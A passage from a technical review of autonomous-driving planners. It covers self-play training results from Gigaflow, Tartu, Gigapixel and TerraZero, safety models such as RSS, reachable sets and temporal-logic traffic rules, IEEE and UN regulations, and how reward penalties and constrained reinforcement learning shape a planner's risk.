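The researchers reviewed every collision in the nuPlan and Waymax tests. They judged five of the 187 in Waymax to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed the rest to the benchmark's own cars or to scenes that began with a collision already in progress, typically with a pedestrian. In a separate test of the unprotected left turn, the policy turned when a scripted oncoming car yielded and waited when the car did not.

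The paper's most quoted result is an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, defined as collisions or leaving the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with the US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. The comparison is weak evidence about real roads. The test put 50 copies of the policy, all set to drive cautiously, on the training maps, with no human drivers or cars from another maker. The researchers also removed the random disturbances, restored normal traffic lights and made each car perceive vehicles as slightly larger than they were. The distance is equivalent to 17.5 years of continuous driving, at an average of about 20 km/h. The result is good evidence that cautious copies can share a road for a very long time without an incident.

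### The same approach on the streets of Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach, aiming to put a car on the road in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. On the CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes, the policies scored 30 and 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

The Tartu replication was inexact. Its networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and practised for the equivalent of 630 and 57 years, instead of 9,500. Gigaflow also trained on variants of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies had never driven on one. The gap therefore can't be attributed to any single cause, but some of the failures the researchers watched in recordings had little to do with scale.

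Researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by the policy that scored 29. In about 84% of them, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red. This was legal in training, but CARLA penalises a car that has not yet fully entered the junction. In the other 16%, the car passed the light by swerving into the oncoming lane. The training software represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised the car for touching it, so the car could avoid the penalty by driving round the line. This is known as reward hacking, which means collecting the reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

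Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its penalty for doing so was very similar to theirs. They have no firm explanation for the difference.

The car also committed 117 stop-sign violations. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers left out any penalty for driving past a stop sign. In 62% of the violations, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it yielded but stopped before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

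The copies of the policy learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. In one test, two copies approached a junction at the same time, one on the main road and the other behind a yield line. None of the 63 encounters ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one case.

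The policy also behaved inconsistently towards pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of people waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove across in front.

### From object lists to camera images

Gigaflow and the Tartu policies receive lists of objects and road lines, but many newer planners work from camera images. Running self-play on realistic images would be extremely slow, because the computer would have to draw billions of pictures and pass each one through a large network. Two groups have instead trained a small teacher planner on object lists and then trained a camera-based student planner to drive like it.

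Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built a simulator called Gigapixel that draws traffic as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips. Their teacher practised for 25 billion steps. The student then drove every car in the simulator from the simple images, while the teacher supplied the trajectory it would have chosen in each situation. Training minimised the difference:

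average of L(π_student(image), π_teacher(objects))

The average covers situations that the student's own driving produces, so the student learns to recover from its own mistakes. In a test with a smaller network, this method, called DAgger, reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from the same images.

To adapt the planner to real cameras, the researchers paired photographs with box drawings of the same scenes. They froze the planning part of the network and retrained only the vision part until the two images in each pair produced similar internal signals.

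The comparison below uses two versions of a planner called DrivoR. HUGSIM is a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets in photographic detail. Scores on HUGSIM and on NAVSIM's navhard set are out of 100.

| Planner | Test | Trained on human driving | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses among 64 trajectories | HUGSIM | 35.7 | 38.5 |
| Outputs one trajectory | HUGSIM | 20.7 | 33.2 |
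| Chooses among 64 trajectories | navhard | 48.3 | 50.1 |
| Outputs one trajectory | navhard | 25.5 | 29.5 |

The gain is large for the simple planner but small for the stronger one. When the stronger planner also learned from human-based training data with simulated recoveries from errors, it scored 38.1 on HUGSIM and 54.7 on navhard. Self-play scored only slightly higher than this on HUGSIM, and lower on navhard.

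Another experiment separates the effect of the student's own driving from that of the copies around it. The simple planner scored 18.6 on HUGSIM when it only copied the teacher's recorded driving, 30.1 when it drove one car itself during training, and 33.2 when it drove all of them. Most of the improvement came from exposing the student to its own errors, while surrounding it with copies of itself added about three points.

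In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) reused more of the teacher. They trained the teacher for 2.4 billion simulated kilometres, froze its decision-making layers and replaced its object inputs with a network that reads camera images. About 51 hours of images, each matched to a list of the objects in the scene, were enough to train this network. The student scored 0.490 on 88 HUGSIM scenarios, compared with 0.452 for the best published baseline and 0.520 for the teacher, which still had exact object positions. The lead over the baseline is modest. The student scored 0.461, 0.445 and 0.490 when trained on 60%, 80% and 100% of the images, so some of the variation is probably noise. These scores cannot be compared with Gigapixel's because the scenarios differ and the researchers had to redefine two of the score's terms.

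Box drawings leave out brake lights, hand signals, debris and weather, so a student cannot learn about them from the teacher. *Pictura* (2026) describes another simulator with a similar approach, which draws a simplified camera-like view on the same chip that runs the policy so that self-play can use images at high speed.

TerraTransfer's teacher practised in a simulator called TerraZero, which works with object lists. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) also used the simulator to train a separate planner without cameras. That planner scored 94.19 on nuPlan, just above Gigaflow's 93.8. On interPlan, the benchmark with roadworks and crashed vehicles, it scored 70.87, against 63.66 for the best earlier planner. The interPlan gain is larger, but TerraZero's training scenes contain the same kinds of hazard, so the test was less unfamiliar to the planner. The researchers also adjusted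 the policy's reward settings for each benchmark, without retraining it.

### Conventions that other drivers do not share

In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a program that plays well against itself tends to play well against anyone. Driving also requires coordination. When a car on a main road meets one on a side road, there are two equilibria, as in the merge, because either car could yield to the other. Self-play can settle on the wrong one, in which the car on the main road waits, because copies that share this convention still receive the full reward. A human driver on the main road will expect the car on the side road to wait.

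Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that policies had fewer collisions among the kind of partners they had practised with. They trained one policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, rewarded only with +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. It collided in 1.0% of test scenes among its copies, and in 2.7% among cars that replayed recorded human paths. Policies that practised only against the recordings caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with those recordings, but in 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves.

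The replayed cars do not react, as in nuPlan's non-reactive mode, so the test is unfairly hard in some scenes. The test also cannot show how a real driver would respond to an odd manoeuvre.

### Adding human driving to the objective

The first remedy is to keep the policy close to human habits while it practises. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a small policy, τ, to copy human drivers, and added a penalty for departing from it:

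L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · average of KL(τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from those of the human-like policy. λ sets the weight of this divergence relative to the reward. The results below come from 10,000 scenes with replayed human traffic.

| Human driving used | Collisions the policy caused | Drove off the road | Reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road |
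|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With half an hour of human driving data, the policy caused two thirds fewer collisions. The share of drives that left the road more than doubled, however, so the overall success rate hardly changed. The trade-off still looks worthwhile, because the remaining collisions were milder. The share of collisions with a change in speed above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23% to 2%. The policy also kept longer gaps and yielded more at junctions. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the rate of collisions it caused was still between 2.1% and 2.8%.

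A larger imitation model can provide the same kind of guidance. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the policy for actions that a model trained on a large set of human recordings would predict. Wu and colleagues compared it with other methods on a Waymo benchmark that scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. HR-PPO, in the second row, is an earlier method that uses a smaller imitation model.

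| Method | Use of human driving | Realism, vehicles | Realism, pedestrians and cyclists | Vehicle collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | None | 0.710 | 0.648 | 3.8% |
| HR-PPO | Small imitation model | 0.716 | 0.668 | 4.4% |
| *SPACeR* | Large imitation model | 0.741 | 0.729 | 3.6% |
| TerraZero | None, but varied rewards and partners | 0.740 | 0.688 | 0.6% |

Models given varied training matched the large imitation model for vehicles without using any human driving data, but human recordings still helped for pedestrians and cyclists. Realism is also a poor guide to safety, as the last column shows.

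### Practising with a wider range of partners

Varied rewards, which Gigaflow introduced at scale, produce varied drivers. In the Tartu training traffic, almost half of all collisions involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. A careful partner made little difference to a careless driver's crash rate. Even after practising with this mixture, the Tartu policies relied too heavily on others to cooperate. When one of them pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both cars sometimes braked and ended up in deadlock.

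One possible reason is that varied rewards give the partners different goals, but all of them still run the same network. TerraZero therefore adds partners that do not learn. Some follow simple rules for keeping a gap, with cautious and assertive settings that can change during a drive. Others use a planner modelled on PDM-Closed, a rule-based system that scores well on nuPlan but poorly on interPlan. TerraZero also includes jaywalkers, parked lorries and crashed cars. *SHRED* (2026) instead gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and ways of moving.

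The interPlan result suggests that this variety helps, but the evidence is indirect. TerraZero also differs from Gigaflow in its maps, inputs and training method, so the score does not isolate the effect of the partners.

There is even less evidence about how these policies drive among other makers' cars. These studies tested their policies with replayed human drivers and rule-based traffic, but not with another developer's learned planner. A useful first test would be to train several policies separately, each with its own random start and reward settings, and put them on the same road. If they collided more often with one another than with their own copies, the developers would know that each policy had learned conventions that the others didn't share.

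HUGSIM's "Extreme" scenarios give a rough idea of what can happen with unfamiliar drivers, because some of the other cars try to hit the ego vehicle. Both camera-based students scored lower there than the planners they were compared with. Gigapixel's stronger planner scored 21.6, against 32.5 for the version trained on human driving. Rowe and colleagues found that the self-play planner tended to yield to hostile cars and get stuck, while the other version often escaped by driving fast. The self-play planner's caution lowered its score but made its collisions less violent, with an average impact speed of 1.95 m/s across all the scenarios, compared with 5.27 m/s for the other version.

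Adapting to an unfamiliar driver also requires some memory of what that driver has just done. Gigaflow's policy has no memory, and neither does TerraZero's standard policy. Both choose actions from the current scene, including the other cars' positions and speeds. They can react when an oncoming car slows down, but they cannot consider that the same car did not give way five seconds earlier. One of the two Tartu policies had a memory. It performed no better overall than the other, but the two differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of memory.

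Developers can also limit the consequences of a wrong guess about another driver. PlusAI (2026), which makes software for automated lorries, uses self-play to practise difficult negotiations in traffic. Its planner proposes several trajectories, and a separate layer checks them for collisions and other basic constraints before the lorry follows one.

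## How can "safe" be written down when every driver has duties?

A layer that checks trajectories, like the one in PlusAI's lorries, needs a definition of "safe" to check them against. No car in traffic can guarantee that it will avoid a collision whatever other drivers do, so a definition that required this would keep cars off the road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway with others on every side. Any of them could swerve into it, and it would have nowhere to go.

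Every usable definition of "safe" assumes something about the other drivers, such as how hard they may brake or whether they will stay in their lane. Human drivers rely on such assumptions too. The law requires them to take reasonable care, which allows some trust that others will also behave reasonably. Engineers have written these assumptions down as distance formulas, sets of positions that other cars can reach, and traffic rules in formal logic.

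### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, developed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It consists of formulas for safe distances and rules for what to do when a distance becomes too short.

The simplest case has a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f in the same lane. The front car suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_r or more. The safe distance follows in three steps:

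1. During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
2. It then needs a further (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r to stop.
3. The front car stops after v_f² / 2b_f.

If the front car brakes harder than the rear car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. It is therefore enough to make sure that some gap remains at the end. The initial gap must be at least

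d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it, and it then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The four terms are 10, 0.25, 55.1 and 25 metres, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres. Other assumptions give very different answers at the same speed:

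| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The cars and the road are the same in every row. If an engineer chooses the 12.8-metre gap and the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the rear car will hit the front car at a closing speed of about 11 m/s.

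### The proper response, and who is to blame

A safe distance is useful only if the rules also specify how to respond when the gap becomes too short. In RSS, the situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below d_min. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than the limit a during its response time, after which it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must not move off. The front car must brake no harder than b_f.

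The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. A car starts in a safe situation. If the situation becomes dangerous, the proper response leads to either another safe situation or a full stop, with no collision on the way, and the same argument then applies again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes and to junctions, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules.

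That conclusion requires each car to stay within the limits that the others assume for it. Suppose one maker's car follows exactly 40.4 metres behind another maker's car, which brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car needs five more metres to stop than it has, and it hits the front car at about 6 m/s.

The ego vehicle can apply the rules to each nearby car separately and obey the strictest resulting limit. This works only because of how the duties are divided. If a front car also had to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

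**Sideways distance** works similarly. The cars must be far enough apart that, if both accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways, a small gap μ remains. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a μ of 10 centimetres, two cars with no initial sideways speed need 16 centimetres between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.4 metres.

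Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the distance that became unsafe last determines the response. If the ego vehicle is merging while already too close to car B lengthwise, the sideways distance is the last to become unsafe, so the ego vehicle must stop moving sideways and B need not brake. If B was far enough back when the ego vehicle entered the lane but then gets too close, B must brake.

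At junctions, a situation is safe if the car without priority can still stop before it enters the other car's route. With the parameters of the first example, an ego vehicle approaching an unprotected left turn at 2 m/s must be at least 2.4 metres from the oncoming lane. A driver with priority must still try to avoid a collision. If a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a driver with a green light must brake if there is enough room.

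RSS assigns responsibility for a collision to whoever failed to make the proper response. It also requires a car to avoid a collision that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

### Everywhere another car could lawfully be

Instead of comparing two stopping distances, a planner can calculate every position that another car could occupy at each future moment. This is the car's reachable set, R(t). If O(t) is the space that the ego vehicle will occupy, its trajectory is safe when

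O(t) ∩ R_i(t) = ∅ for every other car i and every time t

which means that the two never overlap.

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) describes one way to calculate the set of positions another car could reach. The software starts from that car's current position and applies the strongest possible acceleration and braking at each step, as far as the traffic rules allow. It then enlarges the set to allow for the size of the ego vehicle. To cover the moments between steps, it draws a rectangle around each pair of consecutive sets.

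In the merge example, a car at 90 km/h could be up to 24 metres from its expected position after four seconds. If the planner assumes that nobody exceeds a limit of 100 km/h, the car could be only about 10 metres ahead of that position. Other rules can exclude whole areas. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives an example with a no-passing sign, where the software removes every movement that would break the rule.

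How much driver behaviour to exclude is partly a decision about responsibility. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes an approach that excludes any behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) varies how hard each of two merging cars may brake, accelerate or steer, and finds that this substantially moves the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

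Assuming that drivers obey the rules is dangerous because people break them. A reachable set that assumed full obedience would not have contained the path of the speeding car that hit the Cruise vehicle in 2022. A planner could reduce this risk by dropping an assumption about a car as soon as it detects that car breaking the rule.

Reachable sets also grow quickly. The 24 metres in the merge example would be only 1.5 metres after one second. Reachable sets are therefore better for checking the next second or two than for planning a whole merge.

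### Traffic rules as formulas

Distance formulas and reachable sets are of little use for expressing rules about stop signs, overtaking or giving way. Temporal logic can express these rules because it adds words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to ordinary logic.

German traffic law contains a rule that the distance to the vehicle ahead must generally be large enough to stop behind it, even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a way to check driving decisions by a language model, turns this into a formula:

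always (if another car is directly ahead, then gap > d_safe)

d_safe = v t_d + v² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed and t_d is its reaction time. The formula is the RSS distance without the acceleration during the response time, so the first example gives 35 metres instead of 40.4.

Basic temporal logic shows only whether a trajectory meets a rule. Signal temporal logic also measures by how much the trajectory meets or breaks it, as *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) notes. For the distance rule, this measure is the safety margin, gap − d_safe. Suppose both cars start at 20 m/s, 38 metres apart. The front car slows at 2 m/s² for two seconds and then holds its speed. The ego vehicle reacts after one second and brakes at 3 m/s².

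| Time | Ego speed | Front car's speed | Gap | d_safe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 38.0 m | 35.0 m | +3.0 m |
| 1 s | 20 m/s | 18 m/s | 37.0 m | 39.8 m | −2.8 m |
| 2 s | 17 m/s | 16 m/s | 35.5 m | 28.6 m | +6.9 m |
| 3 s | 14 m/s | 16 m/s | 36.0 m | 15.5 m | +20.5 m |

Under a rule that begins with "always", a trajectory's score is its value at the worst moment, so this trajectory breaks the rule by 2.8 metres. The same trajectory would comply if the rule instead required the driver to restore a lost gap within two seconds.

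Legal language makes that wording difficult. The German rule contains the word "generally", which leaves room for exceptions such as vehicles in a convoy or cars moving off after a queue. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles this with two formulas, one for driving that clearly complies and one for clear violations. The second covers only vehicles that are outside a convoy and travelling faster than 10 m/s. Cases that satisfy neither formula remain undecided.

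Rules can also conflict. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) mentions earlier work on Australian overtaking rules that deals with conflicts by ranking the rules. In a strict ranking, the planner compares two trajectories on the most important rule first, and considers the next rule only if the trajectories tie.

Suppose the ranking puts avoiding collisions first, staying out of the oncoming lane where there is a solid line second, and making progress third. If a cyclist falls in front of the car and the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross the line. But if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, the same ranking keeps the car behind it indefinitely, because staying out of the oncoming lane ranks above making progress. An engineer has to add an exception for blocked lanes and define what counts as blocked.

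The number of rules is a practical obstacle too. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* found no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules in 2020. In the worst case, planning time can grow exponentially with the size of the rules, according to *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025).

These definitions can be combined. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS distance in temporal-logic formulas that describe dangerous situations. Engineers can also use these formulas to generate tests. A safety filter can enforce any of these definitions while the car is driving.

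### Objections to RSS

The parameters are an obvious weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the front car might brake very hard makes the model more reliable but the driving more timid, and they want regulators to set the values. *SafeCast* (2025), which presents a traffic forecasting system, instead estimates the values from the recorded movements of the cars involved. This adapts the model to local driving, but recordings of ordinary traffic contain few emergency stops, so the hardest braking in the data may be well below what the front car can do.

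In dense traffic, long gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry and encourage other drivers to move into them. At 72 km/h, a lane of 4.5-metre cars would carry about 1,600 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres, and about 4,200 with gaps of 12.8 metres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) suggests several ways to make the model less cautious. For example, it could allow swerving as well as braking, which would shorten the required distance when there is room to swerve. It could also take account of turn signals.

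RSS also permits some assertiveness. Its inventors reject the idea that a careful driver must never make anyone else slow down, and *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists a separate rule against waiting forever for a perfect gap. But the distance formulas do not enforce that rule, so they do not prevent deadlock.

Hidden road users create a different problem, because a car cannot respond to something it has not detected. If the ego vehicle had to assume that a car at any speed might be behind every building, it could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets it assume that hidden cars keep to a reasonable speed. RSS also lets it assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run out. The second assumption keeps traffic moving, but drivers are taught to expect children to run out near schools and playgrounds.

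Reachable sets can include such hidden road users. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) tested a planner that did this at three simulated junctions. The planner avoided every collision and still made reasonable progress. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) describes these methods as hard to tune without disrupting traffic. One improvement is to use earlier observations, as *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) does to rule out impossible hidden vehicles. If the ego vehicle saw an empty stretch of road a second ago, a car can be hiding there now only if it had time to arrive unseen.

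The formulas also depend on the ego vehicle's measurements being correct. In the first example, if the front car is travelling at 18 m/s rather than the measured 20, the safe distance is 45.1 metres, not 40.4. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and propose using at least two independent systems to detect any object. An engineer can also allow for the largest likely measurement error in the formula, but this makes the required gap even longer.

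The most serious ethical objection is that a car can avoid blame without avoiding harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. They conclude that the car can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible.

Suppose the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second. At 50 km/h, it hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. At 30 km/h, it stops with more than three metres to spare. The car is not at fault under RSS in either case. The RSS duty to avoid accidents caused by others applies only once the danger has appeared, so the car does not have to slow down beforehand. A planner designed to reduce harm would slow down if the pedestrian seemed distracted, and RSS allows this. RSS is better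 understood as a minimum standard than as a full account of careful driving.

Under RSS, sometimes none of the vehicles in a collision is to blame. For example, if a car is following another at a safe distance and the one in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, the following car may have no room to stop or swerve and may hit that vehicle. The following car was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance, but the driver in front broke that assumption and avoided the collision.

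### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to assume

IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that a developer's safety model has to consider. It does not prescribe RSS or any other model. It does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and following it does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe (IEEE, 2022).

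A companion document, IEEE 3321, appeared in April 2025. It covers how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops and check the results, according to IEEE (2025). An amendment, IEEE 2846a, added lane-change scenarios and more types of road user in May 2026.

IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists eight voting companies in the working group, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora. If they agreed on which assumptions to make, it would help cars from different makers share a road. But two companies can consider the same assumption and choose different values for it, which is how the 10 m/s² collision above could occur.

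### How UN Regulation 157 judges a collision

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h with a person available to take over. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. A collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it in simulation.

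The regulation offers two models of that driver. In the first, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then increases the braking to about 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. In the second, the driver brakes in proportion to the danger. With both cars at 20 m/s, this driver starts to brake when the gap falls below 40.4 metres, reaches 2 m/s² halfway to 21.8 metres, and brakes at 4 m/s² at 21.8 metres. The 40.4-metre gap happens to match the RSS example, though the assumptions differ. The proper response in RSS is to brake at 4 m/s² or more as soon as the response time is over, even if the gap is only slightly too short.

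Because the models differ, the verdict on a collision can depend on which one an investigator uses. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore checks each generated conflict against the second driver model, RSS and a third reference model.

The regulation also contains direct formulas. If another car cuts in at a lower speed, the system must avoid a collision when the time to collision is greater than

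v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. For a difference of 10 m/s, this is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. The duty applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the car cuts in closer than that, the formula does not require the system to avoid a collision, although it must still try to reduce the risk.

For lane changes, the regulation takes into account that other drivers may speed. When the sensors detect nobody behind, the system must assume that a car is approaching from just beyond their range at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. A lane change must not force that car to brake harder than 3 m/s². For an ego vehicle at 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 130 km/h, the sensors must therefore have a range of about 81 metres to the rear. An exception for blocked lanes lets the car move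 partly into the next lane to pass an obstacle if a full lane change is impossible and the manoeuvre does not increase the risk.

In 2025, the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules adopted a change that limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025). In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed clarifying the wording of the duty to avoid preventable collisions and requiring manufacturers to report critical incidents (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026).

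In June 2026, the same forum approved broader rules, the first global ones for fully autonomous driving systems. They include common safety requirements and a shared method of validation, as UN News reports in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, went to the participating countries on 30 July. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, according to the United Nations notification (2026). The United States is considering a parallel text, and NHTSA has invited comments on it in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

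## Can a planner be made safe through its reward?

The simplest way to build a definition of safety into a learned planner is to reduce its reward when the car violates that definition during training. A policy trained this way may still take a risky left turn to save a few seconds, as in the earlier example.

### How much risk a penalty allows

Suppose a risky manoeuvre, such as pushing into a tight gap, wins a waypoint worth 0.25. A collision costs 2 points and ends the drive, and the rest of the drive is worth F. A car that holds back collects F. If the manoeuvre has a collision probability p, attempting it has an expected return of

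(1 − p)(0.25 + F) − 2p

This is greater than F when

p < 0.25 / (2.25 + F)

For F = 1.5, the threshold is 6.7%, so the policy with the highest reward will accept up to one crash in 15 attempts.

These numbers are realistic. Sisask and colleagues rewarded their Tartu policies with 0.25 points for each waypoint and set the penalty for hitting another vehicle at C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in m/s and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 36 km/h, the penalty is 2 points with the highest weight. With a weight of 0.1, it is 0.2 points, less than the reward for one waypoint, and the drive continues after the collision. An engineer who later chooses C for a real car therefore also chooses how much risk the car will take.

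*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes a way to expose such choices. The method finds the crash risk at which driving has the same expected reward as leaving the car parked, then converts that risk into kilometres per collision. In the example, the reward is 1.75 for a successful drive, −2 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, so driving has the higher expected reward until the crash risk reaches 47%. For 10 km drives, that is about one collision every 21 km. To match the US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, the crash penalty would have to be about 145,000.

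### Why a huge penalty does not solve the problem

If the penalty for crashing is very large, a car may learn to stay where it is. Suppose the penalty is 250,000 and a partly trained policy crashes in one drive out of 1,000. Driving then has an expected return of about −250, while standing still earns zero. A car that stands still also gets no practice, so its driving does not improve. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) explains that when cars in training are penalized much more often than they reach their goals, the critic's value estimates become too low, training makes acceleration less likely, and the cars stop moving.

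Rare collisions also give the policy little to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, considered a reward between −1 and 1 for ordinary drives and −r for an accident with probability p. To keep accidents that rare, r must be much larger than 1/p. The variance of the reward is then roughly

p r²

If the probability of an accident per drive, p, is one in a million and the penalty, r, is 10 million points, the variance is 100 million. Accidents lower the average reward by 10 points, but measuring that effect to within about one point takes 100 million drives. A batch of 10,000 drives has a 99% chance of containing no accident, and a single accident lowers the batch's average by 1,000 points. The policy therefore learns nothing about accidents from most batches and changes sharply after the few that contain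 one.

One remedy is to concentrate training on the informative cases. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) points out that if ordinary drives contribute nothing to the learning signal on average, leaving them out keeps the signal correct on average and makes it less noisy. This approach still requires someone to find or create the dangerous cases.

Engineers can also penalise events that are more common than crashes, such as running a red light or getting too close to another car. In *MindDrive* (2025), adding penalties for collisions, leaving the route, and violating traffic lights and stop signs raised a planner's success rate, but conflicts between the penalties made the planner worse at overtaking. A planner can also exploit each extra penalty, as when the Tartu car drove round the line that represented a red light.

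### Letting training set the penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If J_R is the expected return and J_C the expected total cost of a drive, the task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The usual method combines the two quantities using a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

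L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between changing the policy to increase L and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier acts as a collision penalty that rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is within it. *CRLLK* (Easwaran, 2025) describes a lane-keeping system that uses two multipliers to weight lane and collision costs, so nobody has to tune the weights by hand.

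The engineer now chooses an acceptable collision rate, which is easier to justify than a number of points. But the multiplier reacts late. Suppose the limit is 1%, η is 10 and the policy crashes in 5% of drives. The multiplier rises by 0.4 per update. If it goes too high and the policy stops crashing, the multiplier falls by only 0.1 per update, so the car stays too cautious for a long time. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle between violations and excessive caution. It proposes adding a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multiplier is still adjusting.

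A multiplier does not remove the earlier difficulties. Training still has to estimate J_C from sampled drives, so enforcing a limit of one collision in a million drives requires an enormous sample. A planner can also satisfy the limit by keeping the car parked.

### Average, tail and per-step limits

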